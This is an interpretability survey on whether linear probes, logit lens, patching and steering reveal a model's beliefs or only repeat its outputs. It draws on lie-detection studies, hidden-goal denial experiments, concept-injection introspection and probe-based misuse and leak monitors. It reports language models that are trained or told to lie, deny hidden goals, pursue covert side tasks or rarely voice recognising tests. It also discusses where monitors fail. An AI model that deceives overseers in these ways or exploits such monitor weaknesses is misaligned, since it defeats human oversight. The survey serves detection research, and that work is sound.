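Ordinary held-out testing would not have caught the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained under one reference prompt and then left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials across all 14 variants. When a new probe was trained for each variant on ally trials only, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This suggests that the low scores came from retraining the probe, rather than from some wordings making the model hide the truth.

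On the variant with the largest gap, both probes were 100 percent accurate on held-out ally trials, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Much of the apparent difference between prompts therefore came from using different probes. But keeping one probe fixed is not always better. When probes from this game were reused on one where the model had to work out the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

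In the first game, the bit is written in the prompt. A perfect probe may therefore only be reading the model's copy of the prompt, and anyone with the text could do as well. The second game requires the model to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and define the bit as 1 if P has fewer. On Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, none of the models that had to infer the bit lied about it reliably, so the experiment has not yet combined an inferred fact with consistent deception.

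For the belief score, the researcher would have to add contexts in which the model lies and also replace the labels with ones from outside the model, because the current labels are the model's own answers.

### Counts that do not reach the answer

Using a task that the model usually fails also separates the right answer from the model's answer, without making the model lie. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) had Qwen3-8B read passages and answer counting questions, such as how many cats a passage mentioned. Garcia averaged the activations over the animal words into one vector per passage. A linear probe on these vectors predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, but when Garcia applied the logit lens to the same vectors, the correct number ranked first among the number tokens at most 23.4 percent of the time.

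These two figures exaggerate the gap, because R² and accuracy are different scales and no single position in the model has the averaged vector. At the last token, from which the model answers, the lens peaked at 41.6 percent. A separate test with counts from 1 to 9 gives a better comparison. Rounding a probe's prediction to the nearest whole number gave the right count 98.7 percent of the time, while the model's top digit was right only 13.7 percent of the time, so the probe could not have been merely repeating the model's answer.

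Garcia explains the gap geometrically. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding rows for the numbers averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer, compared with an average of 0.013 for random directions. Almost any two directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the low value shows only that the count direction is no better aligned with the number outputs than chance. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115, so closer alignment is possible.

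As with the belief direction, a cosine near zero rules out only the direct path to the logits. The lens at the last token improved from about layer 22 onward, which suggests that later layers in this model convert the count, though with limited success.

Garcia then retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits. Accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the choice was limited to digits, but it was zero when the model wrote freely. Training those rows on correct counts amounts to fitting a new nine-way probe to the final vector, so the result is more evidence that the count is decodable but can't show that the original model was using it. Retraining a small part of the attention weights instead gave 83.1 percent accuracy when the model wrote freely, so the fault was evidently not confined to the last step.

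A probe trained on shuffled counts had an R² of about zero, so memorisation does not explain the result. But the averaged activations already gave an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, before the model had done much computation. The probe may have partly detected the layout of the passage there, and anyone who had the passage could count the cats without the activations.

### Does the model suppress the right count?

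*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) found a similar gap when models counted letters. The prompts took the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were right little more than a third of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". Yet at most layers, linear probes on the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80 percent accuracy, even for words the probes had not been trained on.

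The information was harder to recover where the model needed it. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt. Datta and colleagues argue that the model also actively suppresses the right answer near the end. They applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated

gap = probability of the answer the model finally gives − probability of the correct answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the last layer added about 9 percentage points to the gap, the last perceptron about 8, and the one before it about 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last perceptron.

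Part of this result follows from how they measured it. They calculated the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong. The model's final answer is by definition its most probable token, so on these prompts the gap must end above zero. In early layers, the lens usually gives both answers very little probability and the gap is close to zero, so it has to grow in later layers. It can grow even while the correct answer becomes more likely. If the wrong answer goes from 0.10 to 0.60 and the correct one from 0.05 to 0.30, the gap increases from 0.05 to 0.30 although the correct answer is now six times as likely. Showing suppression would require finding a particular component that lowers the correct answer's logit relative to its rivals. The probes are better evidence than the gap, and show that the model encodes the count in a form its answer does not reflect.

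### Four kinds of confidence in one conversation

The experiments so far treat the output as a single thing, whereas *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) takes three measures of confidence from the output and a fourth from a probe on the last layer. Tran followed all four across two turns of a conversation. The model answered a short factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, pushed a wrong answer or supplied the correct one. The three output measures are the confidence the model states in words, the average likelihood of the tokens in its answer, and P(True), the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. Tran trained the probe to predict whether first-turn answers were correct and then kept it fixed.

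The table gives the average change from the first turn to the second for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pushes a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

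When the user simply asks again, the model states less confidence while its answer becomes more likely. An internal score could therefore rise with one output measure and fall with the other, and controlling for only one could fail to remove the other's influence.

The probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 when the user asked again and the answer stayed wrong, so it did not follow the truth. It rose by an average of 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the model gave up a correct answer. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whether the model keeps or settles on an answer. On first-turn answers, being correct and being settled probably went together, so those results are ambiguous in the same way as the ally trials.

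A probe tends to give very low scores to the wrong answers it was trained on, so almost any change at the next turn would raise them. Tran therefore repeated the test on questions the probe had not seen. For answers that stayed wrong, the score still rose by 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.39, and by 0.20 on Llama-3-8B. The rise did not hold up on the other four models, although it had been positive on every model before this check.

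The probe was also less useful for finding wrong answers than P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness on unseen questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while P(True)'s went from 0.852 to 0.862. The study did not intervene on activations, so it can't show whether what the probe detects affects the answers.

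### What steering can and cannot show

None of these tasks shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers can use the probe's direction as a steering vector and see whether the model's answer changes.

The edit changes the probe's own score regardless of the model's answer, so only the answer can provide evidence. In the two-number example, the belief direction was (2, 1) and the activation (1, 1) had a belief score of 3. Adding the direction gives (3, 2), which scores 8 even if the edit has no effect on the model's answer.

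Even if pushing an activation along a direction changes the answer, that doesn't show that the direction represents a belief. The answer direction, along which the logit difference is measured, would pass this test better than almost any other, because pushing a late activation along it is the most direct way to change the answer. A direction used in a circular metric can therefore appear to have the strongest causal effect. An edit is more informative when it changes an output that the edited direction doesn't encode. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6.

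Jayabahu steered a Gemma-2-9B model that had instructions to lie. On trials where the bit was 1, the direction from the mixed probe moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 37 and 52 percent, while the direction from the ally-only probe moved it between 16 and 93 percent. The mixed probe measured truth better, but its direction changed the answers less, as one would expect if the ally-only direction contained more of the answer. The steering also added the same vector on every trial, so it may have pushed the model towards answering "1" rather than towards the truth. On trials where the bit was 0, the mixed direction never produced a truthful answer.

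### Readable before it has an effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the relation between probes, outputs and steering through training. The study used Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. This gave 192 combinations, and Xun measured three things in each:

- internal readability, the AUROC of a linear probe for the target property;
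- output readability, the AUROC of the model's own margin, meaning the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token;
- causal effect, the change in that margin after adding the probe's direction to the activation, compared with the effect of random directions of the same length.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size after 1,000 training steps. The output's AUROC rose much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it was 0.524 at the start, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Because the margin contained almost no information at the early checkpoints, the probes can't have been repeating it there.

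Xun found almost no causal effects. In 43 of 48 pairs of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than random directions would. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 training steps, and one went the right way. About two of the 48 pairs would pass the threshold by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence of a causal effect.

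Probes may detect the property in a barely trained model just because the prompt contains it, so early detection doesn't establish that the model learns to represent the property before it learns to use it. Heap and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders that random transformers keep a lot of information about their input. The earliest checkpoint here had already been trained for 1,000 steps, so running the same probes on an untrained model would help separate what the model learned from what it carried over from the prompt.

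The missing causal effects are also limited evidence, because the edits may have been too small. The standard edit had a length of 1, and by the end of training the largest model's activations typically extended more than twice that far along the probe's direction. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 logits, which would change a probability of 50 percent to 50.4. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat across the strengths tested. In Jayabahu's game, a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie almost never became truthful under pushes of up to 1.35 times the length of a typical activation. A Qwen2.5-14B model trained to lie became truthful more often under a push of 2.18 times that length, which Jayabahu did not try on Gemma. Edits that large may work by disrupting the model, so these results don't establish whether a model normally uses the direction.

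Xun preregistered two hypotheses about when control over the model emerges, but the results did not clearly settle either. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. The causal measure also depends on the answer margin, so an internal state that influenced only something else, such as how the model would explain its answer, would have counted as having no effect.

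### The yardstick in patching is the output

Activation patching has the same limitation. It changes activations inside the model, but researchers usually judge the result by a logit difference, which measures the output.

The best-known example is a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to carry out a task, which Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2. On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". They replaced the activations outside the circuit and calculated how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was left:

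logit difference recovered = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

The result was 87 percent, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this figure depended heavily on the details of the test.

The original test replaced the outputs of whole components outside the circuit. Since the circuit consists of particular connections between components, Miller and colleagues instead replaced all the other connections. The median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit alone favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. The score was lower when the replacement activations came from another prompt rather than an average over many prompts, and lower still when they replaced activations this way at every token position.

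The order of the arithmetic also mattered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average to 125 percent. The 87 percent figure came from averaging first, and the other order gave a substantially higher one. The circuit matched the model on average but often not on individual prompts. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands, because the ratio becomes enormous when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

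These choices also determine what task the circuit has to perform. Filling the gaps with averages from similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the circuit must also compute that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues confirmed that the choice of replacement matters, using tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they recovered the correct circuits perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same kind of replacement as the search.

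The 87 percent figure can still be accurate as a description of an effect on two logits, but we can't tell from it what the circuit represents. A logit difference of 3 could come from logits of 15 and 12 or of 2 and −1, and in the second case a third word might have a much higher logit than either name.

In the letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues used patching to support their account of suppression. They scored each patch by how much of a logit difference it restored. Patching one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B worsened the score by 10 to 15 percent. This result does not independently confirm their account, because the score is another measurement of the same logits. For patching, they also kept only prompts on which the unaltered model favoured the correct answer, whereas their lens analysis used prompts that it got wrong.

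### Asking a model about its own activations

An intervention can also test whether a model can report on its own internal state. In *concept injection*, a researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and asks whether it notices anything. Unlike with ordinary self-reports, the researcher knows the right answer. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In the prompt, Lindsey told the models that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

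When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the answer from its own text. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

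To succeed, the model must say "yes" and then name the concept. Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" on any topic, so the intervention directly changes the output used to judge it. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the "yes".

### How a shift towards "yes" can look like detection

An injection might raise the probability of "yes" to any question, either directly or by making the model less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

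That is the right control, but counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on every question. If the introspection question starts at −4, the probability of "yes" rises from 2 to 27 percent. The starting rate of 2 percent could easily produce no false alarms in 100 trials. If a control question whose answer is obviously "no" starts at −8, the same shift raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03 to only 0.7 percent. The control would then appear to rule out a shift that was present on both questions. Researchers need to compare the logits or use control questions on which the model starts out equally sure of "no".

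Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compared the logits in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They injected concepts while the model read a sentence and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they adjusted for the model's initial preference for "no", detection accuracy was 97.3 percent (chance is 50 percent) for strong injections at layer 0. They then asked factual questions under the same injections, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit difference rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

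So in this model, apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes". The adjusted accuracy of 97.3 percent was also misleading because it measured how often the logit difference on the detection question rose, not how often the model reported noticing something. The logit difference started at −3.96, so after an average rise of 3.19 it was still negative and the model would typically have answered "no".

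This does not refute the result on Claude, because that experiment used a much more capable model, sampled the answers and injected the concept throughout the reply. *Introspection or Entropy* later ran a similar comparison on open models and concluded that these models do not meet Lindsey's criteria for introspection. Other researchers can't repeat the logit comparison on Claude because its weights are not public.

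### Replications in larger open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 54 percent of injections at its best layer and Llama up to 32 percent. They named the right concept much less often, at most 14 percent of the time for Qwen and 13 percent for Llama.

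Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen, under injection, had little tendency to say "yes" to simple factual questions. But when the question resembled the introspection prompt, the injection produced false answers. At one of the combinations of layer and strength where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Its detection rate for its own injections exceeded the rates of all these false reports only at some layers. They therefore accept that the effect is real, but much narrower than the headline rates suggest.

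The paper's best evidence against a general shift towards "yes" comes from the logit lens. On trials where the models denied that there had been an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections lowered that ratio. A uniform push towards "yes" can't explain both results, but a push specific to questions worded like the introspection prompt could.

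A model's "yes" can reflect real detection even if the model can't identify the injected thought. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald also put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, so that it was visible in the text. This improved naming more than detection at every layer, and still produced no false alarms without an injection. They conclude that the models detect something unusual but mostly guess what it is, and that correct guesses come from the injection's direct effect on the words the models produce.

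*Latent Introspection* (2026) limited the injection to the earlier part of the conversation, so it was no longer being applied while the model answered. The model, a Qwen with 32 billion parameters, usually denied the injection, but the logit lens showed a signal inside the model that weakened in the final layers. After the researchers added accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The small rise in false alarms means the prompt did not simply make the model say "yes" more often, but it can't rule out a bias that appears only when the prompt and an injection are both present. The questions about hands and cows revealed such a bias in the larger Qwen model.

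### Asking where instead of whether

A reply to the essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* proposed injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A general bias towards "yes" would not help the model pick the right sentence. The reply reported that larger models did better.

Hahami and colleagues ran a test of this kind by injecting a concept into one of ten sentences. Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown no real detection on the yes-or-no question, picked the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. When they injected the concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. They moved the injection through every position, so a preference for certain sentences or numbers can't explain the result. The yes-or-no question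 had evidently failed to reveal information that the model could use.

Success on this task need not imply genuine access to internal states, although the reply argues that it must. The model picked the right sentence well above chance only when the injection was in roughly the first eight layers, and it did best at layer 2. An edit that early is close to changing the words themselves. The altered sentence may stand out from the others, as a misspelled one would, and attract more attention in later layers. The model would then be detecting something odd about its input without representing its own state. Claude's introspection worked best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network, so the best-controlled positive result and the best-known one concern different kinds of intervention in very different models.

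Lindsey also cautions that models never encounter injected vectors in training or in use, and that it's unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. A model that can detect an injected vector may still be unable to report a belief it formed in the ordinary way. The secret-bit game has a similar limitation, because its lies are one token long and follow a rule stated in the prompt or learned from explicit rewards. Researchers use artificial tasks because they can know the right answer, but a score that passes on these tasks still has to be tested on the kinds of statements and conversations it is meant for.

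## A worked audit, and when an output proxy is good enough

A researcher testing a real score can start with the checks that take the least work and stop once the result is clear. The audit below applies all of them to two versions of the belief score. The answer-labelled score is the original, whose direction separates statements the model called "true" from those it called "false". The truth-labelled score uses the same layer and the same subtraction of averages, but the researcher sorts the statements by whether they are true, and half of the training prompts instruct the model to answer falsely. The results are invented, but the numbers are consistent with one another.

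### From the formula to the baselines

Writing out the formula and the source of the labels takes almost no effort. Neither formula contains a logit. The labels come from the model's output for the answer-labelled score and from an encyclopedia for the truth-labelled score. The researcher also checks for hidden selection, such as dropping statements the model got wrong, and finds none.

Next, the researcher plots each score against the logit difference for 1,000 held-out statements. The answer-labelled score forms a narrow band around a straight line, with a correlation of 0.81. The truth-labelled score is more scattered, with a correlation of 0.45. (The plot would also reveal a curved relationship that the correlation misses.)

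The two scores and the logit difference each correlate 0.54 with truth. Controlling for the logit difference leaves a partial correlation with truth of 0.21 for the answer-labelled score and 0.40 for the truth-labelled score, with a standard error of about 0.03.

Comparing the scores with baselines gives a similar result. A predictor that uses only the output has an AUROC of 0.82, and a classifier trained on the wording of the statements has 0.58. Adding the answer-labelled score to the output raises the AUROC by 0.017 (95 percent interval 0.009 to 0.026), and adding the truth-labelled score raises it by 0.059 (0.045 to 0.074). Including the wording in the baseline barely changes either gain. So far, even the answer-labelled score seems to add some information beyond the output.

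Shuffling the labels or randomizing the whole model brings both scores close to chance, as it would for a score that only copied the output. Randomizing only the layers above the measured layer changes the answer-labelled score and leaves the truth-labelled score unchanged, as expected, because only the answer labels depend on the model's output.

The researcher then takes 400 new statements and instructs the model to answer them falsely, which it nearly always does. The logit difference now has an AUROC for truth of 0.18. The answer-labelled score has 0.21, so it still tracks the model's answer, while the truth-labelled score has 0.79. Anyone who can see the instruction can get 0.82 by reversing the logit difference, so the truth-labelled score doesn't yet have a practical advantage.

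### When two tests disagree

The results for the answer-labelled score seem to conflict. It clearly improved on the output, yet it followed the answer when the model lied.

One explanation is that the score contains some information about truth that appears only when the model answers honestly. Another is that the score is only a noisy copy of the model's confidence, and controlling for a single logit difference may not remove all of the effect of confidence. If the second is right, controlling for a better measure of confidence should remove the gain.

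The researcher asks the model about each statement in ten wordings and averages the logit differences. The output's AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.85. The partial correlation of the answer-labelled score falls from 0.21 to 0.03, and its gain over the baseline falls below 0.001. The partial correlation of the truth-labelled score falls only from 0.40 to 0.35, and its gain is still 0.040.

This supports the second explanation. The original gain was real for someone who asks each question once, but rephrasing the question and asking again would have provided the same information. Showing this required a new measurement for which the two explanations predicted different results. Counting how many tests each score passed would not have been enough.

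### What the intervention adds

Changing the activations is the check that takes the most work. The researcher asks the model to label each statement with one letter if it is true and another if it is false, and reassigns the letters on every trial. A change that only makes the model more likely to say the word "true" therefore can't produce the right letter.

Pushing along the answer-labelled direction raises the ordinary logit difference between "true" and "false" by 2.0, but it raises the logit difference between the correct "true" letter and its rival by only 0.1, about as much as random directions do. Pushing along the truth-labelled direction raises the first difference by 0.7 and the second by 0.6.

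*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims such results can support, using refusals of harmful requests as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect under the tested conditions. The experiment doesn't establish that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Claiming that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt requires counterfactual evidence, which an average effect over many prompts doesn't provide.

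The table applies the same reasoning to the audit.

| Check | Answer-labelled | Truth-labelled | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Model's answers | Encyclopedia | The output can enter the first score through its labels, but not the second |
| Correlation with logit difference | 0.81 | 0.45 | Both overlap with the output, the first much more |
| Correlation with truth, raw and controlled | 0.54, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.40 | Both predict something that one logit difference misses |
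| Gain over output, one wording | 0.017 | 0.059 | Both help someone who asks once |
| Shuffled labels, random weights | Near chance | Near chance | Both depend on what the model learned |
| AUROC for truth when the model lies | 0.21 | 0.79 | The first follows the answer; the second follows truth on these prompts |
| Gain over output, ten wordings | Below 0.001 | 0.040 | The first is redundant; the second adds to measured confidence |
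| Effect of a push on the letters | 0.1 | 0.6 | The second direction can affect answers that use new symbols |

None of these results supports the claim that the model believes the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. The audit provides evidence of accuracy and some evidence of use. The researcher would still need to test coherence, for example by checking whether negating a statement reverses the score, and uniformity, for example by checking whether one direction works for both geography and medicine.

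### What a paper should report

A paper should report the raw effect, the controlled effect and the exact covariates together, and specify which output it controlled for. A reader who saw only the raw correlation of 0.54 would think the two scores were equally good. The controlled figure of 0.21 came from one wording, which a reader who saw only that figure would need to know.

Readers also need to know how much work went into the baseline. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another to reveal a secret for up to 20 rounds, and trained a probe on activations to predict, before each reply or action, whether it would contain the secret. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. A commercial text monitor with no training on the task reached 0.75, and a simple classifier trained on the words in the same labelled examples reached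 0.96, so nearly all of the probe's lead over the monitor came from training rather than from the activations. Raghav tried two versions of the classifier and reported the better one. Raghav also compared only calls from the same scenario and round, so no method could score well just by expecting leaks early.

Anything the researcher chose, such as the layer, needs the same care. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to act or abstain, chose each probe's layer using only the training data, so the reported accuracy doesn't benefit from picking the best layer on the test set. Thresholds can matter even more. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated an earlier study whose probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the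 threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

An audit should report an interval for the difference between the probe's score and the baseline's, not just for each score. Mishra and colleagues did this when their probe nearly tied with entropy. They also reported that the probe beat entropy in 72 percent of resamples but that entropy had the lower calibration error, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the measure.

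Finally, the wording of the claim should match the evidence. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to compare 185 claims in interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5 percent could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The figure fell to 47 percent after they excused some conventional phrases. Both figures are rough, since seven models agreed only moderately on how to classify the claims. The researchers also classify "encodes" inconsistently, listing it among the strongest claims in their annotation guide but as an example of mere association in their checklist for authors. The checklist is still useful for getting authors to write down the exact quantity they measured, the kind of evidence their method provides, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and where the result applies.

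### The case for a useful correlate

A metric that repeats the model's output is good enough for many purposes, even though we counted this as a fault earlier in the audit. People often want a prediction that uses little compute or is available early, and don't need to know what the model internally represents as true.

The probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini are a good example. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The alternative was to have a language model read every request, which can double the cost of a service. They compared the methods on a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks:

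| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked directly | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.18% |

The selected probe did slightly worse than the two stronger models but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe's answer when its score was extreme, and sending the remaining 8 percent of requests to Flash, gave a lower error rate than either alone. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but that matters little given the difference in cost.

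The probe would be a circular metric if it only predicted what Flash would answer when asked whether a request was an attack. It would still be worth using, because it would save the cost of asking Flash. Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have found Gemini's concept of malice, and Joshi and colleagues cite Kramár et al. as a model of matching claims to evidence.

A probe can also be useful because it can flag a problem early. Raghav's probe caught 82 percent of leaking calls before the agent had written anything, at a threshold that flagged 5 percent of harmless calls during development. It also flagged disclosures that the agent was allowed to make, so it seems to have predicted what the agent would write more than whether the agent would break a rule. That kind of prediction suits an early warning of leaks, but stopping the agent at every alarm would also have ended most harmless episodes.

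But the prompt is available as early as the activations, and Raghav's word classifier read the prompt. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence beat a probe for false answers on six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, and the remaining argument for the probe is also that it works before the model generates any tokens. However, the computation that produces the last prompt activation also produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer. An early probe should have to beat both those probabilities and a classifier that reads the prompt.

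A probe can also be useful without providing new information. Training it on labelled examples can capture a distinction that is hard to describe in a prompt, and it may give better-calibrated probabilities than the model does when prompted for them.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turns this attitude into a research policy. The team recommends judging methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on a real safety problem. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, and concluded that it learned far more from trying to use them. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting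 first, and adding complexity only after they fail.

### The case for information the output lacks

A circular monitor, which only predicts the model's answer, doesn't help when that answer is in doubt. If a model lies about its goals, the monitor will predict the lie, however little compute it uses and however well it did on honest examples.

Some evidence already suggests that what models say can differ from what they can recognise. Donnelly and colleagues describe a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 percent of the time, against 11.0 percent for the older model. Someone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

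In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a test case in which two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. One was trained to have it and is lying, while the other has a different goal and is telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads them can't tell which model is lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

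This is strong evidence that the probe goes beyond the text, but not that it goes beyond the output. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had responded truthfully, and compared the probability of an admission with that of a denial. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. So a text baseline and a logit baseline give opposite impressions of the same probe. The words don't reveal the lie, but the probabilities of words the model didn't choose often do. (The medians don't show whether combining the two scores would help.)

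The case for using activations is much stronger in another experiment, where agents pursued a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The best probes beat the models' own probabilities. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model also flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in those episodes than a separate text monitor did.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector will help auditors find bad behaviour, even if it detects something that merely accompanies lying. The *strong hope* is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie (0.50 is chance). Cooney and colleagues conclude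 that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes later did well on most of the same kinds of trained liars, but those results were reported as AUROC, which, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Testing the strong hope is also circular. To test a detector of false statements that a model disbelieves, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test only on models whose lies they can detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues checked beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why a judge that read the same reasoning did best, at 0.82.

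Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to those customers, but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to users on a free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. They may be right, but a probe that simply failed on free users would give the same result.

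Activations also don't always help when the output doesn't show the property being measured. When the prompt stated that Donnelly and colleagues' model wasn't being tested, the model used its test symbol less than 1 percent of the time on every set of prompts, so the symbol does depend on whether the model treats itself as being tested. Yet on one of the four sets used to compare detection methods, the best linear probe, the best Jacobian lens score and the activation oracle all had intervals that included chance.

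### Which test a claim needs

The two sides disagree more about how far success on one task carries over to another than about particular experiments. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy task is informative only if what the method relies on there also matters elsewhere. The Gemini results give them some support, since the averaged linear probe missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts but 99 percent of those hidden in very long ones. But Kramár and colleagues discovered this failure by testing on long prompts, and fixed most of it by changing how the probe combines tokens, without a theory of what the probe represents.

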